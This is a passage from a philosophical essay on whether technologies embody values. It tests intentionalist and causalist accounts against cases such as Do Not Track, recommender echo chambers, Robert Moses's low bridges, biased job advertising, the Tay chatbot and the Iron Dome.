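Kroes and van de Poel think the debate about neutrality should be about values of this kind. Almost everyone agrees that artefacts have instrumental value, but Kroes and van de Poel doubt that instrumental value is really value. A knife's sharpness, for example, doesn't give anyone a reason to cut anything. Someone who has a reason to slice a loaf also has a reason to use a knife, but the second reason comes from the first and from the good sense of choosing suitable means.

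The ring is still an imperfect model for technology, because its value has nothing to do with how the jeweller designed it. Kroes and van de Poel therefore count only values that result from an artefact's designed properties. They adapt an idea from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, separating the properties that generate a value from the conditions that can help or block it. A speed bump's shape and purpose generate traffic safety. If a racing club builds one into its track as a test of skill, drivers will take it as fast as they can, and it will not make anyone safer. The new setting blocks the value, although the bump's design still has the potential to produce it.

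Safety may not be a final value of dikes, since one could say that a dike is simply a means to safety. Kroes and van de Poel answer that a dike's function, protection from flooding, is hard to distinguish from the safety of the people it protects. But that depends on how one describes the function. One can say that a dike holds back water without mentioning safety, much as one can say that a hygrometer measures humidity without mentioning paintings. Kroes and van de Poel even allow that a "museum hygrometer", if one existed, might have the function of protecting paintings.

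Causalists have a similar difficulty in deciding how finely to divide an artefact's uses. Intentionalists can at least look for an answer in the requirements that the engineers were trying to meet. For dikes, both the design requirements and the legal norms refer to safety.

### Use plans

The definition also depends on what counts as using something properly. Kroes and van de Poel take their answer from the philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, who hold that designing an artefact always includes designing a use plan, which is a plan for reaching some goal with the artefact. The designers communicate this plan to users through instructions, training or the artefact's appearance. The use plan for a pulse oximeter, for example, might be to clip it to a warm finger, keep the hand still and wait for the number to settle. On this view, a physical object becomes an artefact by having a use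 plan attached to it.

Proper use then means following the plan, and the embodied value is the value that results when people follow it. Intentionalists can therefore distinguish use from misuse. A driver who speeds over bumps because he enjoys the jolt makes the street more dangerous, but he is ignoring the plan, so his behaviour doesn't count against the bump's embodied value. Similarly, an artefact doesn't acquire a disvalue just because somebody finds a harmful use for it.

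Kroes and van de Poel point out that following the plan can realise somewhat different values in different settings. Designers can also make embodiment too easy by writing an unrealistic plan. A password program might be extremely secure if its users memorise forty new random characters every morning. It embodies security by this definition, although almost nobody will get any security from it. Kroes and van de Poel accept that embodying a value in this way would be nearly worthless, because designing for values aims to realise them in practice. They add that designers are responsible for anticipating what users will really do. Designers may sometimes reasonably ask people to change their habits, but in other cases they should change the plan.

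### One browser setting, three different values

The Do Not Track setting, which several web browsers used to offer, shows how far the intended, embodied and realised values can diverge. It was a response to companies that follow people across websites and record what they read and buy.

W3C, the consortium that publishes technical standards for the web, recorded the intended values on its page *Tracking Protection Working Group*, where it gives the group's purpose as improving "user privacy and user control".

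*Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) sets out the design that the group eventually published. A browser can add a short message to each page request. "DNT: 1" means that the user prefers not to be tracked, and "DNT: 0" means that she prefers to allow it. If she has not chosen, the browser must send neither, so that the message reflects her decision and not the browser company's. A website can send back a message about its own tracking, but the specification does not require it to stop tracking her. The specification leaves that to separate rules, and warns that expressing a preference does not mean that every recipient will comply.

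Someone who follows this use plan exactly will succeed in telling websites what she wants. That gives her some control over the message but no privacy, so the embodied value is more limited than the intended one.

A defender of the design could reply that websites are also users of the system and that the plan was for them to honour the message, so Do Not Track embodied privacy and the websites misused it. The group was indeed working on a companion document about compliance. But the design explicitly left open what the recipient must do, so it is hard to read it as including a plan for the recipient to obey.

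The realised value was different again. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, explains in *How do I turn on the Do Not Track feature?* that it removed the setting from version 135 because many sites ignored the request and the setting could sometimes reduce privacy. This could happen through "fingerprinting", in which a tracker recognises a browser by combining small details such as its language, screen size and settings. According to SC Media, Apple had already dropped Do Not Track from its Safari browser in March 2019 because of fingerprinting.

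A request for privacy can help a tracker, as a rough calculation shows. SC Media cites a survey in which 32.3 per cent of Firefox users kept the setting permanently on. Suppose a tracker has narrowed a visitor down to one of 1,000 Firefox users it cannot tell apart, and the same percentage of them use the setting. If the visitor's browser sends the request, only 323 candidates remain. The user loses only a little privacy this way, but gets no benefit from the request if everyone ignores it.

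The designers thus intended privacy and control, but their design embodied a way to state a preference. Many users ended up with the same privacy as before, or slightly less.

### Repairing the gap

Kroes and van de Poel want designers to monitor the values that people realise in practice and to use what they learn to improve the design. If a system embodies the intended value but people don't realise it, better instructions or enforcement may be enough. If the system never embodied the intended value, its designers have to change the system as well. If a system causes a harm that nobody had considered, they have to revise their aims, for example by adding resistance to fingerprinting.

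People disagree about how Do Not Track should have been fixed. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Stronger Privacy for Californians* attributes its failure to regulation rather than implementation, because no law required websites to comply. The lack of a law explains much of the failure, but regulators would also have needed to define compliance, since the specification did not.

Global Privacy Control, the successor to Do Not Track, tells a website not to sell the user's personal information, share it with third parties or use it to target advertising in another context (Rijo, *Explaining GPC*, 2026). This request is more definite than a preference not to be tracked, and it matches rights that several American states have given their residents. California already requires businesses to honour such signals. Every web browser must offer one by 1 January 2027, according to *California's Opt Me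 Out Act* (2026) by CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency.

These changes have not yet closed the gap. Rijo reports that a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites found that Google ignored the new signal in 86 per cent of cases. The rules are also still changing. On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) opened public comment on proposed regulations for opt-out signals. The new signal, like the old one, is a single bit of information, so it could also help with fingerprinting.

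### From a value to a test

A word like "privacy" is too vague for a programmer to turn directly into code. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) recommends a "values hierarchy", in which designers translate a value into norms for a particular setting and then the norms into requirements. He uses a health app to show that the requirements depend on what the designers mean by privacy.

| What privacy means | What the app needs |
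|---|---|
| Secrecy: other people don't know the information | It collects as little as possible, stores it anonymously where it can, and deletes it after a time |
| Control: people decide who gets their information | It lets users choose what to share and with whom, keeps track of their choices, and lets them change their minds |
| Contextual integrity: information goes only where it is appropriate | It has built-in rules that, for example, let medical data reach a doctor but not an employer |

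Designers can also work up the hierarchy by asking what an existing requirement is for. If the app deletes data after thirty days to save money, the deletion is not evidence that anyone designed the app for privacy. The hierarchy thus connects the philosophical definition with documents that engineers produce anyway. It also shows that the claim "this app embodies privacy" is incomplete, because an app can meet every requirement for privacy as control while collecting far more data than privacy as secrecy would allow.

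Once there is a prototype, van de Poel suggests testing whether it realises the intended value when people follow the use plan. Testers of the health app might share a blood test with a doctor, refuse to share it with an employer, and then check what data left the phone. He also recommends testing how well the prototype realises the value when people use it in unexpected ways. The testers could reuse an old password or lend the phone to a relative. An app that protects privacy only when everyone follows the use plan may still embody privacy, but its designers will want to know how fragile the protection is before they release it.

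A causalist can run the same tests but has more trouble deciding which ones matter, because a prototype has no central uses yet. Causalists would have to predict those uses, and for a new kind of product the designers' use plan might well be the best available guide.

Researchers do not always check this way. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) applies the distinction between intended, embodied and realised values to 43 research papers on whether people can trust AI systems. Transparency was an intended value in 26 of them and fairness in 19, but 34 of the 43 did not explicitly verify or validate their results. The review reports a significant gap between the three kinds of value, but supports this with individual examples, not a measurement. It therefore doesn't establish how often real systems fail to embody what their designers intended.

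A team testing its own prototype also has the advantage of knowing what it intended, while a hospital that buys the finished health app has only the app and whatever paperwork the team kept.

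## Can the intentionalist account deal with unintended harm, unknown intentions and new uses?

A hospital that buys a health app can test it to find out what it does, but on the intentionalist account the hospital must also find out what the designers intended before it can say which values the app embodies. The designers may have left, disagreed with one another or never considered the question. Critics add that people can use an artefact in ways its designers never imagined, and that an artefact can cause unintended harm as regularly as it produces intended benefits. Van de Poel has replied to several of these objections, though some of his replies bring the intentionalist account closer to the causalist one.

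### Echo chambers that nobody wanted

Van de Poel considers a recommender system that designers built to serve its customers but that systematically feeds echo chambers, in which people mostly hear their own opinions repeated. On his account, the system does not embody the disvalues at issue, untruth and a lack of respect, because nobody designed it for either. He concedes that this might seem mistaken.

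A toy model with invented figures shows how such a harm can arise without a plan. Suppose half of the political videos a man sees lean left and half lean right. He finishes 60 per cent of the left-leaning ones and 40 per cent of the others. Each week the system divides its suggestions in proportion to what he finished the week before, which multiplies the ratio of left to right by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5:

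ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning videos after *n* weeks = 1.5<sup>n</sup>

After five weeks, 88 per cent of his suggestions lean left, and after ten weeks, 98 per cent. His tastes have not changed. He would still finish four in ten of the right-leaning videos, but the system hardly ever shows him one. The designers only wanted to show him videos he would finish. Real recommenders are far more complicated, and how much they narrow what people see is an empirical question, but one system that works roughly like this is enough for the objection.

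Van de Poel could avoid the problem by dropping the requirement of intention, as Klenk does. Van de Poel refuses because he thinks the bread knife would then embody killing, and artefacts in general would embody far too many values. This objection doesn't show that intention is needed, because Brey's restriction to central uses already rules out the bread knife case without mentioning intentions. The restriction does not rule out the recommender, because watching the suggested videos is its central use.

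Van de Poel himself replies that designers keep revising artefacts after releasing them. If a disvalue keeps occurring, at some point it is no longer enough that the designers don't intend it, and they have a duty to redesign the system to aim at the opposite value. Until they do, he says, the recommender fails to embody certain positive values, which is different from embodying untruth.

This is sound advice for designers, but it explains less than it seems to, because failing to embody a value is extremely common. A kettle also fails to embody truth, but that doesn't matter because kettles don't mislead anyone. The recommender's failure matters because the system regularly leads people away from the truth, and a causalist would start with that fact.

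Neither the recommender nor a system that picks videos at random was designed for truth, so on the intentionalist account neither embodies it, yet only the recommender creates echo chambers. An intentionalist can still express this difference by saying that the recommender *realises* a disvalue when people use it. But the same term covers the accidental death of a motorcyclist on a speed bump in thick fog, whereas the echo chambers result from the recommender's design when people use it properly in ordinary circumstances. An intentionalist could add a helpful category for regular, unplanned harms of proper use, but it would be the same as Brey's category of embedded disvalue.

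The reply also leaves it unclear when the duty to redesign begins. *Value Change and Technological Design* (van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), which van de Poel co-wrote, suggests part of an answer by recommending that designers monitor a technology throughout its life and redesign it when necessary. One of its examples is the wind turbine, which engineers designed mainly for sustainability. Studies later found that the noise can disturb people living nearby and damage their mental health. Monitoring would have alerted a manufacturer to this early, so a manufacturer that did not monitor its turbines could not plead ignorance for long. The duty plausibly begins when a reasonably attentive maker would have found out about the harm.

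### Is a harm intended once the company knows about it?

Suppose the recommender's engineers write a report about the echo chambers, and the managers read it and change nothing. The company now foresees the harm and accepts it. If that makes the harm intended, the intentionalist can say the system embodies it after all.

One test is whether the managers would think their plan had failed if the harm disappeared and everything else stayed the same. If people watched just as many videos but met a wider range of opinions, the managers would presumably be pleased, so they are tolerating the echo chambers rather than aiming at them. United Airlines, by contrast, would have considered its 30-minute penalty a failure if rival flights had stayed at the top of the screen. Kroes and van de Poel's remark that car pollution results from design without being intended suggests they would draw the line in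 the same place.

The answer changes if the managers learn that people in echo chambers watch longer and tell the engineers to strengthen the effect. The echo chambers are then a means to profit. The engineers have worked to produce them, and the system produces them because of that work, so it meets the intentionalist's conditions.

In ordinary speech, whether people call an effect intentional can depend on whether it is good or bad. In an experiment that Klenk cites, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who adopts a profitable plan knowing that it will harm the environment, but not caring whether it does. Most said that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the plan would help the environment and he was equally indifferent, most said that he did not help it intentionally. An intentionalist who followed this usage would count known harms as intended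 but not known benefits, so systems would embody disvalues more easily than values. Whether a company intended an effect would also depend partly on whether the effect was bad, which would make its intentions even harder to establish from its records.

It seems better to keep the strict sense of "intended", though the consequence is awkward. A company could leave the echo chambers in place for ten years to save money, and its recommender would never embody a disvalue. A competitor's recommender, running identical code, would embody one because the competitor's managers wanted echo chambers. The intentionalist can condemn the first company, perhaps severely, for neglecting its duty, but viewers would notice no difference between the two products.

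### Reading intentions off a finished design

Klenk's objection about knowledge starts from the fact that many different aims can lead to the same design. A designer might make one part of a product out of wood because wood is cheap, local, smooth to the touch, healthier than the alternatives or nice to look at. Examining the finished part won't reveal which of these reasons the designer had. Similarly, a messaging program might lack read receipts because its designers cared about privacy, or because they ran out of time.

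Design briefs and lists of requirements are the obvious source of evidence when designers' intentions are unknown. Van de Poel's "values hierarchy", which connects each requirement to the value behind it, would provide this kind of evidence. Klenk grants that outsiders could draw fairly reliable conclusions about intentions from such documents when they survive and the company is willing to share them.

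But he thinks the account would have a problem even if records were perfect. Suppose one firm designs a medicine cabinet lock to keep children safe, and records this aim. Another firm copies the lock exactly, and records only that it saw a gap in the market for small locks. Both locks protect children equally well, but on the intentionalist account the original embodies child safety and the copy may not.

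An intentionalist could accept this by comparing the copied lock to a forged banknote, which may be physically identical to a genuine one. The comparison doesn't help much, because a bank must honour only the genuine note, whereas the father can do the same things with either lock. A better response is that a firm that deliberately copies a lock usually adopts its use plan too, even if its motive is profit. If the copy still comes with instructions to lock medicines away from children, it is also for child safety. This response covers ordinary copying, but not a copier who writes entirely new instructions.

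Klenk also asks whose intentions count when designers disagree. One engineer may add encryption to protect users, while her manager approves it to please a large customer and a colleague thinks it a waste of time. Kroes and van de Poel set a low threshold for "designed for", so one person's successful effort might be enough. But then a single employee could embed a value, or a disvalue, that nobody else in the company knew about. It would be more sensible to go by the requirements the team adopted and ignore the members' private reasons, as people do with a committee's decisions. If the team adopted no requirement about the value, Klenk's question may have no answer.

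None of this proves the intentionalist account false, and Klenk doesn't present his objections about knowledge as conclusive. A fact can exist even if nobody can discover it. Designers who want to build privacy into a program generally know that they want to, so the objection matters less to them. But the account is much less useful to buyers and critics, who need to judge finished products, often without access to the designers.

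### How much do designers decide?

Even complete records of everybody's intentions would leave out some of what shapes a design. In *Thinking About Design*, Feng and Feenberg (2008) criticise what they call "strong intentionality", the view that designers are powerful and that their products express what they intended. They associate it with Donald Norman, a writer on design who blames bad products largely on engineers, programmers and managers doing work that professional designers should do. Feng and Feenberg think this view neglects conflicts among users, constraints on designers and the assumptions of the surrounding culture.

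In their example, people in Dutch cities regard cyclists as natural users of the road, and engineers provide lanes for them. In most of North America, people associate roads with cars, so an engineer there might leave out the cycle lane without deciding anything about cyclists. Technical standards can have a similar effect, because an engineer who follows one may repeat a value judgement that somebody made decades ago and everyone has since forgotten.

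Feng and Feenberg also distrust the sharp distinction between intended and unintended consequences, and they quote Winner's remark that "the technological deck has been stacked in advance to favor certain social interests". Winner thinks that focusing on whether somebody meant to do harm is often unhelpful.

This criticism counts only partly against the intentionalists. Kroes and van de Poel don't claim that designers control everything. A Dutch engineer who designs a cycle lane for safety meets their conditions even if her culture gave her the idea. The criticism does count against the stronger claim that an artefact embodies *only* the values somebody designed it for. That claim implies that the road without a cycle lane embodies no disvalue concerning cyclists, although it endangers them every day.

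### Robert Moses's low bridges

Moses's overpasses on Long Island should suit the intentionalist account, because they are the standard example of a designer building his politics into a structure. In *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) write that researchers still compare facial recognition software and ranking algorithms to the overpasses. Longo and Coeckelbergh doubt that the comparison fits social media algorithms, which keep changing. According to Winner, Moses built about two hundred overpasses low enough to discourage buses from using his parkways, the landscaped roads that led towards Jones Beach. This would have kept away poor and black New Yorkers, who depended on public transport.

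Winner took the story from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traces Caro's evidence to two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, said Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, noticed while driving that a bridge looked low, measured the next one at eleven feet at the kerb, and concluded that Moses had wanted to keep buses out. Unlike Shapiro, who was reporting what Moses wanted, Koppelman inferred the motive from the height, which is the sort of inference Klenk distrusts.

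Joerges could find no earlier source for the motive, and he offers innocent explanations for the bridges' height. American parkways generally excluded buses and lorries, a practice that went back to the nineteenth century, when planners thought of parkways as long, narrow parks. Higher bridges would also have cost considerably more. And people could reach the Long Island beaches by other roads. Joerges still calls Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel". The historian Kenneth Jackson also thinks Caro is wrong about the bridges. According to History News Network, he cites the designer Arnold Vollmer, who said the height was due to cost.

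If Moses was only following custom, bridges on other parkways should be about as low as his. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, compared 20 bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that the clearances on the Southern State were substantially lower. They averaged 107.6 inches eastbound, or just under nine feet, and four were below eight feet, according to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*.

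Custom therefore doesn't fully explain the bridges' height. But someone who wanted to save money would also have built low, so measurements can't show whether the motive was thrift or prejudice. An opinion piece from the Manhattan Institute makes a similar point about the measurements. It adds that in the summer of 1937 a bus company advertised daily services from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach, and that most of the people low bridges would have excluded in those years were working-class whites.

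The rule against buses can support either side. If buses could not use the parkways anyway, low bridges would have been pointless as a barrier, which favours the explanation from cost. But a legislature can repeal a rule far more easily than anyone can raise two hundred bridges, so a man who wanted to exclude buses permanently had a reason to build low bridges as well as seek a ban. *Robert Moses Is A Racist Whatever* (2022), a blog post, quotes Caro as saying that, according to Shapiro, Moses's side sought the ban itself to keep poor people, and particularly poor people of colour, away from Jones Beach. This is hearsay, and the ban matched the practice elsewhere, so it is weak evidence on its own.

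Caro's notes from his interview with Shapiro have since gone on display. West Side Rag (2024) reports that they cover the low bridges and a practice of steering trips for poor children to beaches on the North Shore. The notes are good evidence of what Shapiro told Caro, but not that Shapiro remembered Moses's instructions correctly several decades later.

Moses also vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach. Together with Shapiro's testimony and the unusual heights, this makes it more likely than not that he wanted to keep people without cars away. The evidence for a racial aim is weaker, and an intentionalist who says that the bridges embody racism relies mainly on one man's memory. If a letter turned up proving that Moses cared only about the cost, then no matter whom the bridges had kept off the beach, the intentionalist would have to conclude that they had never embodied racism.

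The causalist asks whether the bridges tended to keep people away, given that the rules already kept buses off the parkways. This is easier to investigate than the intentionalist's question, but still not easy. Other causes certainly contributed. In 1951 Moses wrote that the one-way fare of 80 cents was driving low-income families to Coney Island instead. Surveys of passengers at the time might have separated the effect of the fare from that of the route without any reference to what Moses wanted.

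In his reply to two critics, *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), Joerges denies that his own version of the story is definitive, or that Moses's intentions matter much to his argument. He mainly objects to scholars using a simplified story to teach a general lesson about artefacts. Philosophers therefore have good reason to treat the bridges as a hypothetical example, as Kroes and van de Poel do when they assess them using Winner's version.

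### New uses for old artefacts

If designers determine an artefact's values when they create it, those values should be hard to change afterwards. Klenk calls this the "original sin" objection. On the intentionalist account, an artefact can lose a value by ceasing to work, but it apparently can't exchange one value for another. Yet people often adapt technologies to new purposes. They have used portable cassette players to listen to religious sermons and rebuilt ordinary cars as low-riders.

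Van de Poel replies by drawing on Vermaas and Houkes, who distinguish several ways of using an artefact. A user can follow the original use plan, depart from it for her own purposes, or work out a new plan and communicate it to others. Van de Poel counts the last as redesign, even if the hardware stays the same, because he treats the use plan as part of the artefact. A preacher who listens to sermons on his own cassette player does not change its values, but if he hands out tapes with instructions for half an hour of devotion a day, he has redesigned the player, and with the new plan it can embody piety.

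This answer works well for deliberate changes of purpose, and even better when somebody also changes the physical design. If engineers start making wind turbines quieter to protect the neighbours' health, the new turbines can embody a value that the old ones did not. A software update can also make a program that people already own embody a new value.

Harmful use plans are a bigger problem for the intentionalist account. Suppose someone posts working instructions for secretly following a former partner with a tracking tag. They have communicated a new use plan with a bad aim. By van de Poel's reasoning, the tag with this plan embodies a disvalue, even if its manufacturer strongly objects. A bread knife with a manual on killing people with it would also embody a disvalue, although the requirement of intention was supposed to rule that out.

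Van de Poel could answer that only the knife combined with the manual embodies killing, not the knife in an ordinary kitchen drawer. But one physical object could then belong to several artefacts at once, and there would be no single answer to whether "the tag" embodies a disvalue. He could instead say that a new plan counts only once enough people accept it, but he would have to say how many people, and which ones. Causalists face the same difficulty with central uses.

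Many new uses develop without anyone planning them. For example, an office chat program might show a green dot beside everyone who is online, so that people know whom they can ask a quick question. Over several years, managers might get into the habit of checking the dots to see who is working, even though nobody proposed this or wrote instructions for it. The program would then tend to harm employees' privacy, but nobody would have redesigned it in any ordinary sense.

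Van de Poel stretches the word "design" when he discusses social conventions. He suggests that pedestrians who keep to the right to avoid bumping into each other have, in a sense, designed this practice for convenience, because convenience is one of their reasons for adopting it. The managers' habit might count as designed in the same way. But "designed for" would then mean little more than that people keep doing something because of what it achieves. A causalist who looks at common, accepted uses would study much the same facts.

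Klenk adds that values themselves may change. Van der Weij and colleagues point out that car designers originally concentrated on protecting the people inside the car, and have gradually paid more attention to cyclists and pedestrians. Tollon suggests that remotely operated drones have changed what courage means in the military. A soldier on the battlefield needs both physical and moral courage, whereas a drone operator can show moral courage by refusing an immoral order without risking being shot.

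An intentionalist can deal with the car by specifying whose safety it embodies. An old car might embody safety for its passengers but not for pedestrians, and the intentionalist doesn't have to decide whether it embodies safety in general. In *Understanding value change* (2022), van de Poel also distinguishes changes in what people value from changes in what is actually good. Only a change in what is good would threaten the intentionalist account, because Kroes and van de Poel tie an artefact's value to the reasons people have, not to their opinions. Van de Poel says there is still no systematic account of how moral values themselves could change. Causalists would need one too, since they also have to say which version of safety a car tends to promote, so this objection favours neither side.

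### Verdicts on five cases

Both accounts deny that the badly designed pacemaker embodies well-being, but only a causalist can add that harm to patients is embedded in it as a disvalue.

Causalists and intentionalists disagree about when the values embedded in the residency match changed. Causalists date the change to when couples became regular participants, while intentionalists date it to when somebody redesigned the procedure.

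| Case | Causalist verdict | Intentionalist verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sound sea dike | Safety is embedded, because the dike regularly prevents floods in its central use. | It embodies safety, because engineers designed it for safety and it protects people as a result. |
| Badly designed pacemaker | Well-being is not embedded. Harm to patients is, if normal use is more likely to kill than to save. | It does not embody well-being, because it doesn't work. It does not embody harm, because nobody designed it for harm. |
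| Recommender that feeds echo chambers | Harm to truth is embedded, because it recurs when people use the system in the ordinary way. | It embodies no disvalue unless somebody designed it to produce echo chambers. It fails to embody truth, and its designers have a duty to change it. |
| Couples in the old residency match | Unfairness to couples became embedded once couples regularly took part, if the disadvantage was unfair. | The old procedure did not embody unfairness to couples, because nobody designed it to disadvantage them. Later versions can embody fairness to couples, because designers added ranked pairs for their benefit. |
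| Pulse oximeter | Unfairness is embedded, because readings on dark skin are regularly too reassuring and expose these patients to greater risk. | It does not embody unfairness, because there is no sign that anyone designed it to fail on dark skin. Makers who know about the error have a duty to correct it, but their knowledge alone does not make the unfairness embodied. |

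## Are the values in the artefact or only in people?

Causalists and intentionalists disagree about the pulse oximeter, but both assume that artefacts can have embedded values. The philosopher Joseph Pitt rejects this assumption in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill", a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection. He defends a strong form of the neutrality thesis, on which artefacts cannot embody values at all.

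### Looking for a value on a blueprint

Pitt defines a value as a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. He asks where such a value could be on the blueprint for one of Robert Moses's low bridges. The blueprint gives the clearance as a number beside an arrow. If that number is Moses's value, he asks, why isn't the depth of the roadbed, on the same sheet, another? The value is no easier to find in the finished bridge, which consists of stone and pavement, because nobody can say what colour or weight a value has.

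Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, sets out a short argument that artefacts embody values only trivially or not at all. Its premises are that an artefact embodies a value in an interesting sense only if people can identify the value empirically from the artefact, and that they can't.

The trivial sense concerns people's decisions. Suppose builders have a safe way to cast concrete ceilings and hear of a cheaper one. They must decide how much evidence of its safety is enough, and builders who care more about safety will demand more. Pitt grants that the ceiling reflects their choice between safety and money, but everything else people decide on, including tax laws and dinner menus, reflects their choices too. On his view, the apparent value in the ceiling is only a record of what the builders decided, and calling technology value-laden just makes the undisputed point that human decisions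 are.

Pitt also asks whose value an artefact would embody. The football stadium at his university, Virginia Tech, might mean prestige to the president, a step towards a professional career to a player, and everything good about the university to a student.

Heyndels objects that a value is what people endorse, whereas Pitt defines it as the endorsement itself. Justice, for example, is different from anyone's approval of it. If values were endorsements, artefacts could not have them by definition, and Pitt could win the argument without examining any artefacts. Correcting the definition does not answer Pitt's challenge, though, because anyone who says that a calendar program embodies harm to privacy must still explain how to tell.

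Heyndels's explanation starts from functions. Biologists found out that a heart is for pumping blood by studying what hearts do and why animals have them, though weighing a heart would not have revealed this. Artefacts have functions too, which is why a car, unlike a lump of iron, can malfunction. Historians can investigate what a designer meant an artefact to do, and sociologists can discover functions that nobody intended, such as the way a football shirt strengthens a group's ties. Researchers who find that an artefact's function is to protect people from floods, or that its effect is to worsen an inequality, have discovered something morally important by ordinary empirical methods. They don't need to detect value as a physical property of the artefact, but they still need a moral argument to call what they have found good or bad.

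### A weaker neutrality thesis

Some opponents of embedded values concede much more than Pitt does. In *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, Peterson and Spahn (2010) distinguish two neutrality theses. On the strong thesis, artefacts are never moral agents, are never morally responsible for their effects, and never affect the moral evaluation of an action. Peterson and Spahn defend the weak thesis, which keeps the first two claims but allows that artefacts sometimes affect the moral evaluation of an action.

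They reject the strong thesis by comparing two acts. In the first, a terrorist who wants to kill ten million people presses a button on a suitcase containing a small atomic bomb, and the bomb goes off. In the second, he presses the button with the same intention, but the suitcase is empty and nobody is hurt. The acts differ only in whether the suitcase contains a bomb, yet anyone who thinks consequences matter at all must judge them differently.

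Peterson and Spahn still conclude that artefacts are neutral tools with instrumental value at most. Much of their argument is against the philosophers Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers, who hold that an artefact is morally relevant because it changes the actions open to people. Peterson and Spahn reply that a fast yacht gives someone sailing from Syracuse to Athens new options, but so does a storm or a new volcanic island. If changing people's options is enough to make something morally relevant, then technology is not special.

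A causalist can agree that storms tend to drown sailors. Nobody could have designed the storm differently, so people don't call this an embedded disvalue. That is a good reason to treat artefacts separately in ethics, but it concerns what people can do about the harm, not how it comes about.

Another of Peterson and Spahn's examples counts against Klenk's affordance account. Engineers invent a source of enormous amounts of safe, clean energy, but everyone knows for certain that nobody will ever use it. Peterson and Spahn don't see how the invention has made the world any better. Klenk thinks that making something possible can be good even if nobody does it. But the certainty in this example matters a great deal. Passengers are right to value a lifeboat on a voyage that ends safely, because they don't know in advance that it will. If they did, they would have no reason to value the lifeboat.

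Brey, who also denies that artefacts are moral agents, could accept every clause of the weak thesis. He and Peterson and Spahn would still disagree about whether a steady tendency to harm privacy should be called a "disvalue". Peterson and Spahn add that only individual actions are right or wrong, but Brey calls the calendar program bad for privacy, not wrong. Peterson and Spahn disagree more sharply with Kroes and van de Poel, who think artefacts can be valuable for their own sake.

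Kroes and Verbeek describe a position that would count against both sides of the debate. According to traditional ethical theories, only agents and their acts are open to moral judgement, so it is a mistake to call a gun either bad or neutral, just as it is a mistake to call a stone either married or a bachelor.

### Job advertisements, Tay and the Iron Dome

Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They take values to be what people consider important. Values are social, and people keep reinterpreting them. Until the 1970s, for instance, respect for persons was not understood to require medical researchers to get informed consent. An algorithm or a robot, which they call a computational artefact, is a different kind of thing from a value, so it can't contain one. But "AI" can also mean a sociotechnical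 system, which is how Johnson had earlier described the internet. Values can be part of such a system because it includes people.

Their first example is an experiment by Lambrecht and Tucker, who placed an advertisement for jobs in science and engineering on a social network. They designed it to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. The network auctions each advertising space, mostly to the highest bidder, and companies selling consumer products compete hard for young women's attention.

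Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women each open a page with one advertising space, and an employer bids 60 cents to show a job advertisement in each space. Rivals bid more for 300 of the men and 600 of the women. The job advertisement then reaches 700 men and 400 women, although the employer bid the same for everyone and the auction followed the same rule each time. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the gender bias came from the code together with advertisers' preferences and ideas about gender, and was not in the code itself.

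They are right that a programmer who searched the code for a line about women might find nothing to correct. But the code does contain the rule that sells each advertising space to the highest bidder, and that rule reliably turns a difference in prices into a difference in who hears about jobs. The overpass in Brey's example excluded people in the same way, through a correlation that existed outside the structure itself.

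Johnson and Verdicchio also argue that code alone can't stand for bias, because people can observe bias only when the system runs and somebody interprets the results. The old residency match is a counterexample to part of this, since people could tell from the procedure alone that it favoured hospitals. It did so whether or not anyone judged it, though deciding that this was unfair did require human judgement.

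Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to pick up habits of speech from users, better supports Johnson and Verdicchio's view. Trolls coordinated to teach it abuse, and Microsoft shut it down within a day because it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Johnson and Verdicchio say that Tay was racist only as a system that included the people it learned from. They doubt that Microsoft could have prevented this by changing the code alone, since it would also have needed up-to-date knowledge of a society's attitudes and some control over who talked to the bot. This is plausible, but designing a bot to repeat what strangers teach it makes it easier to corrupt.

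Johnson and Verdicchio's third case is the Iron Dome, an Israeli system that intercepts missiles. Its designers intended it to defend Israeli lives. Suppose it does so until Hamas finds a tactic that gets through, such as firing many rockets with very short flight times. The code is unchanged, but Johnson and Verdicchio ask whether the value has now been "disembedded", whether Hamas did this, and whether the opposite value has taken its place.

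A lock becomes less secure when burglars learn to pick it, even though nobody has altered it. Similarly, a causalist can say that the Iron Dome's tendency to protect people has weakened because its surroundings have changed. An intentionalist can say that it still embodies protection against the attacks it was designed for, but that people in Israel no longer realise that value as fully. Neither has to say that it now embodies harm to Israelis, because failing to stop a rocket is different from firing one.

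The Iron Dome also shows how differently people can judge the same artefact. Israelis may see it as protection, while others see it as a tool of domination or an obstacle to peace. They disagree partly about what the system does and partly about whether its effects are good. A causalist needs an account of who is right, but so does anyone who locates the values in the wider system.

The difference in kind is a limited argument against embedding. It rules out values being literally inside code, which nobody in the debate believes, but an artefact can still have a tendency to promote or harm a value. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that artefacts have characteristics that give people reasons to attribute values to them. They also allow engineers to call a line of code an instance of a value if this helps them work, though they think such talk misleads the public.

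A more damaging criticism they make is that affordance accounts concentrate on what an artefact enables its users to do. In the job example, the users are the employers who buy advertisements, but the bias harms the women who never see one, and these women aren't using anything.

### Miller's reply

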